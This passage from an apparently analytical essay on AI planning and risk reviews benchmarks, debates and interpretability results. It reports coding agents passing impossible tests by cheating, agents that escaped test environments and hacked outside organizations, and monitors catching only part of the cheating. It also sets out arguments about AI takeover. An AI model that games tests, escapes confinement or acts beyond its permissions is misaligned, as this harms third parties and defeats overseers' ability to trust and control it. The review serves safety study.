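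This is some evidence for improving a planner's components rather than weakening its search. But the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of doing so, because Tian and colleagues had a simulator that showed which plans had failed. The check also did not significantly help planners that were already sound, and the success rate of one of them fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

More data does not always help. Agrawal and colleagues retrained a world model on the gradient-based planner's own plans and what happened when the agent carried them out. Success didn't change on two of three tasks, and on the third, a maze, it rose from 68 to 88 per cent. Success rose much more when they trained the model on small changes to states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. On the maze, it reached 98 per cent.

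Observing results and replanning also helps. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that never checked the results of its actions succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and 36 per cent when it looked thirty steps ahead. Looking further ahead is another way to plan harder, and here it helped. When the thirty-step planner could observe the result of each step and replan, its success rate rose to 52 per cent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little exploitation on one task and gives a short horizon and constant replanning as the probable reasons.

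Replanning works if the agent can try again after its first mistake, as it usually can in a simulated room. It offers much less protection when that mistake is irreversible.

Language models can also serve as world models, though sometimes very badly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner that used a language model's predictions scored 0 on a small task, while a simple rule with no world model scored 5 and a planner with a verified program as its world model scored 7.5. Bad predictions may not fully explain the zero, because the planner may have been unable to read some of the language model's replies.

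None of these failures hurt anyone, and there is reason to expect such failures to be less dangerous than those caused by bad criteria. A planner misled by its world model usually fails by its own criterion, as when a robot arm drops a cube in the wrong place, so its developers will notice and want to fix it. A planner with a bad criterion can do harm while scoring well, and its developers may be pleased with the score.

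### Coding agents with impossible tests

Current AI agents provide evidence about bad criteria in more realistic tasks. Most are trained policies that produce one step at a time rather than programs that score whole plans, though this leaves open whether they search internally. Their misbehaviour is therefore evidence about what training under optimization pressure produces, and only indirectly about explicit planning.

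In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to put the instructions first and to stop if they found a faulty test.

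These were the rates on realistic tasks with several files and one altered test result:

| Model | Passed by cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |

On simpler tasks with a single function, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, but the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

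Selecting plans for success is most dangerous when acceptable plans almost never succeed. The benchmark measures how an agent behaves in the extreme case, where no acceptable plan succeeds. Real projects with faulty tests will sometimes resemble this case, but the benchmark's cheating rates do not measure how often these agents cheat in ordinary work.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the optimization pressure by letting agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure. This raised the average success rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and the cheating rate on a set of impossible tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

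Instructions made a much larger difference. On one set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent of the time under strict ones. On harder tasks, giving agents an explicit way to hand the problem to a person cut the cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

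An agent that optimized only for passing the tests would have ignored the offer to hand the problem over, since doing so doesn't pass any tests. These agents seem instead to have a strong tendency to make tests pass, which other instructions can often override. That is encouraging for developers who know where the tests are faulty.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made agents worse at the original tasks. Other AI models, used as monitors, caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the harder ones. All the agents were models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

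### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked three organizations on their own, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI had recently disclosed similar incidents. Mousicos (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

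More cases followed within days. OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). A British safety evaluation found that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

These incidents show that an agent can go outside the environment its developers meant to confine it to and affect people who have nothing to do with its task. That possibility used to be hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues had noted in March 2026 that most known examples of reward hacking were benign, but breaking into real organizations is plainly worse than spoiling a score in a game.

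Still, the known harm was limited. The disclosures name only a few organizations, and the companies found out what had happened. Breaking out during a task is also very different from seeking lasting control, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established that agents would seek such control. Calculating how often these incidents happen would also require knowing how many test runs had none.

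## Whether hard tasks require general planning

A chess program can examine millions of positions without endangering anyone, because its plans contain only chess moves. If AI could do important science in a similarly confined way, people might never need a planner that considers everything in the world. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility in September 2021, in two long online conversations moderated by Nate Soares.

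### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo agreed that people would struggle to control an AI of unlimited ability. But he hoped that AI would become far better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. He argued that evolution prepared human brains much more for gaining power than for science, and that developers could train an AI with the opposite emphasis. A machine as good at science as Einstein should therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could already do some reasoning but showed little agency.

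Yudkowsky replied that abilities which look separate often depend on the same underlying skill. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that. He argued that people who don't know how science or conquest works will underestimate how much the two have in common. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, but they can also prove theorems. Skill at proving theorems might likewise extend to manipulating people.

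Ngo thought ignorance could also cause the opposite mistake, of lumping different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

The car analogy is about what a system could do. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might drive red cars forever and never drive a blue one. He worried that the dangerous ability would be so close to the useful one that a small change in the AI's goal would lead the AI to use it.

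### What a theorem leaves out

Yudkowsky made an exception for pure mathematics. He thought that if aliens offered humanity a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, there would be a plausible way to save the world. People could build a system that learned a huge number of shallow patterns by practising on proofs, and combine it with a very deep search. The system might succeed without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do.

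He didn't expect a theorem to be enough, though. He thought whoever first built a powerful AI would have to use it, within three months to two years, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he knew of no proof that would achieve this.

Yudkowsky argued that science is riskier than mathematics, partly because people have to judge the results themselves. An AI scientist also needs a model of the real world to form hypotheses about it. It has to plan as well, because designing an experiment means searching for an arrangement whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another. He thought an AI that analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be more dangerous than one that does mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one that runs experiments.

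Ngo saw planning as a matter of degree. An AI might do excellent experiments for a few days and then lose track of what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky also favored limits like this as a precaution, but he doubted that they would hold reliably. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000.

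Ngo also suggested a planning oracle that would solve only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky thought this would be somewhat safer, but only until somebody gave it a description of the actual world as the hypothetical.

### From chess to the galaxy

A few months later, in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo proposed a way to pin down the disagreement. The dialogue argues that a search for a plan to cure cancer would be dangerous. Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks and asked where the argument starts to work:

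| Task | Does the argument work, according to Ngo? |
|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very probably not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open question |
| Cure cancer | Open question |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open question |
| Take over the United States | Open question |
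| Solve the alignment problem | Open question |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, he was willing to suppose |

The argument has the same structure in every row, so anyone who accepts it for cancer but not for chess has to explain what changes between the two. The commenter DaemonicSigil answered that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a huge company is hard and entangled. A program that only traded shares might manage it, but a company that sells a real product has to outwit its competitors, and a system that can do that is close to being able to outwit people in general.

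Ngo thought this made sense but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knows the threshold.

How isolated a task is can depend on who scores it. JBlack thought the poem was riskier than the Riemann hypothesis, because persuading people to rave about a poem might be easier than writing a great one. It also depends on what the system can consider. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out that a person who had to win at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, instead of studying the game. A general AI might also look for resources, which a chess program can't do.

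Ngo agreed that a highly agentic AI would do undesirable things when given almost any task, but he wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. Humans took over the world but have not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, which he explained by saying that human intelligence is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. Ngo hoped that developers could reverse the order for AI, and get groundbreaking science from systems that were comparatively bad at seizing power. He accepted that this would stop helping at some point, since a sufficiently capable AI could take over the world even if it were worse at that than at anything else.

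MichaelStJules commented that humanity may have left the Riemann hypothesis until later partly because few people cared about it, so the order in which humanity does things is an unreliable guide to their difficulty. In another comment, Zack M. Davis suggested that killing everyone should be fairly easy, since people can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and other conditions. If so, an AI might be able to kill everyone before it could do some of the useful tasks on the list.

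### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that an independently written checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend.

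No catastrophe followed, as Ngo and DaemonicSigil had guessed for this task. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that AI could do superhuman research before it could act autonomously across the real world, and that this order is safer. Snider calls it a lucky coincidence, because AI companies had also been training their models for autonomy.

Yudkowsky reacted very differently in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He wrote that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that the methods should generalize to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Nobody could put that uranium straight into a bomb, but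 the same process might soon produce uranium that was pure enough. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035.

Snider agrees that progress in AI research will probably be fast, but doesn't think the proof makes disaster more likely. Snider and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things, since Snider is arguing about the order in which abilities have arrived so far and Yudkowsky about which ones will arrive next.

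The proof also came from a general language model, Claude, rather than the kind of system Yudkowsky had made an exception for in 2021, a shallow program that did nothing but mathematics. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, says that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude and prompted it patiently. Earlier in 2026, a research version of Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but found a different result while trying. According to Anthropic, it then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Scientific American called that result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers.

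Claude models also act as agents. Rubinstein ran the checks of the proof with Claude Code, a version that can operate a computer, and Anthropic models from the same family had already broken into three organizations during tests.

That fits Yudkowsky's view that these abilities develop together, but it is weak evidence for it, because developers deliberately trained for both. A better test would be to train a model only on mathematics until it surpassed every human mathematician, then measure how well it could hack or persuade. The lack of a catastrophe is also ambiguous because, as DaemonicSigil noted, an AI might realize it could do better by betraying people but still be too weak to get away with it.

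Claude did not do all the planning. According to Alpöge, he had Claude combine two quite different ideas and guided the work to a setting where they might apply, after which Claude far outpaced him. He released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics it uses. Claude generated a written explanation of more than 250,000 pages.

People could still accept the proof safely because it can be checked exactly, unlike a plan for curing cancer. Checking the proof doesn't protect against what a model might do while searching for it, but this search did no known harm.

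### Why training might produce search

Developers don't write a planning procedure into most modern AI systems, so whether a system trained on a hard task becomes a planner depends on what the training favours. John Wentworth argues that training on a wide enough variety of problems will tend to produce general-purpose search, a process that can take almost any goal and return a plan for it.

Wentworth pictures planning as starting with a relaxed problem, which ignores most of the constraints, and using its solution to narrow down the remaining choices, rather than generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first look for a free hour, then choose a store near where they will be at the time, and never think about how much space is in the car. The straight-line distance that guides a route finder works the same way, because it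 would be the length of the best route if nothing were in the way.

Shortcuts like these depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, finding a free hour first is a good way to plan a meeting, a workout or a visit to the cinema. A system could therefore learn a modest number of shortcuts and reuse them for new goals.

Wentworth expects training to find this arrangement because it is compact. A solution that uses few of a network's parameters leaves the others free to take almost any value, so training has more ways to reach it. Storing a separate route for every journey between 1,000 places would require 999,000 routes, while a map and one search method could cover the same journeys in much less space. Search can also be recursive. A planner going from Los Angeles to Seattle may first search for a route to Sacramento, so a method that accepts new destinations will be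 useful even for a single trip.

Ivan Vendrov doubts that training favours search. Search can be described briefly but needs a lot of computation, while the usual training methods give a network a fixed amount of computation for each step and don't strongly reward short descriptions. A network may therefore do better with layers of learned rules. Vendrov's example is AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II* extremely well, very probably without evaluating many possibilities before each action, whereas AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games, considers tens of thousands of positions before a move. Another commenter replied that people could not have invented the steam engine using learned rules alone without a very long process of trial and error.

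The objection about computation is weaker now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A network with too little computation to search within one step can still search across thousands of steps by writing down an idea, testing it and trying another.

Success at a hard task doesn't alone show whether an agent used general planning. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky described how a cat gets better at catching mice. Each failure adjusts small parts of its brain, and later those parts work together to catch a mouse without any obvious search. An observer who saw the cat reliably catch mice from many starting points could not tell from this whether it had compared any plans.

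### Looking inside trained networks

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The program normally combines this network with an explicit search, but the researchers tested the network alone, giving it a position and having it recommend a move. They changed its internal activity on one square at a time and found that the squares involved in future moves could matter a great deal to its choice. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple classifier that read this activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

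A network that outputs moves directly can look ahead, but this doesn't show that it compares many possible futures the way a chess program's explicit search does.

The evidence of planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner or world model. In the network's internal activity, the researchers found predictions of the direction in which the agent would step onto each square and the direction in which it would push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a plan. By editing them, the researchers could make the agent follow a different route.

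The network seemed to extend its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. It also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect of a planner. Its design may have helped, since its layers run several times before each move. Vendrov's objection is weaker against such a network than against one whose layers run only once per move.

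Language models plan too, at least over short distances. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

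The poem experiment comes closest to Wentworth's idea, because the model could find a way to reach a substitute goal. The chess and Sokoban networks each have only one goal. All three systems learned to look ahead without being programmed to, but their plans covered only chess moves, boxes and words. These results don't show that a network trained on isolated tasks will start to plan about the rest of the world.

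### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models*, the 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues, infers what an agent has learned from the choices it makes. Suppose a van trying to cross a busy bridge succeeds with probability $P$, and an observer wants to know whether the agent in charge has learned $P$. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 attempts, such as crossing at most 60 times or crossing more than 60 times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. By changing the threshold from 60 to other numbers, the observer can find where the agent switches goals and use that to estimate $P$.

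The proof limits the error in the estimate, $\hat P$:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 stages and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 stages. An agent that is good at long goals must therefore have learned accurate probabilities, even if nobody can find them inside it. The proof doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, which need not have a world model.

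This supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. An AI that could run a company or cure cancer under many different conditions would need a good model of the people and things it dealt with. But the "world" in the proof is only the environment in which the agent is competent. A system that was general across mathematics would have to model what follows from each step of a proof, but it could do that without knowing anything about bridges or people. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the isolated mathematician Ngo hopes for, although Claude is not that kind of system.

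### Longer reasoning and less consistent failures

Even a general planner is less dangerous if it can't stick to a plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It divides a model's average squared error on a task into a systematic part and a random part, and defines incoherence as the random share:

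$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes and a model estimates the time repeatedly. If it always answers 30, all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. If half its answers are 10 and half are 30, the squared error is the same, but the errors cancel out on average and its incoherence is 1.

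Hägele and colleagues tested leading models of the time on tasks that included graduate-level science questions and programming. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a procedure that minimizes a simple function step by step. As the networks grew, their systematic errors shrank faster than their random ones. The researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

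This is evidence against the idea that systems automatically become single-minded as their tasks get longer. But incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even while a model gets better at everything. Varied behaviour can also serve a constant criterion. A medicine planner that chose the speeding van on half its runs and the false alarm on the other half would look inconsistent, but it would be trying to save minutes every time.

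Random errors are also the easiest kind to remove when a good test is available. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a random mistake at each of 1,000 steps will complete them all without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker catches every mistake and the model can retry the failed step, it needs only about 1,010 tries at individual steps to finish. Lean lets a model work this way on very long proofs. A checker that measured only delivery time would also reject plans that failed by chance, but it would pass the false alarm on every run.
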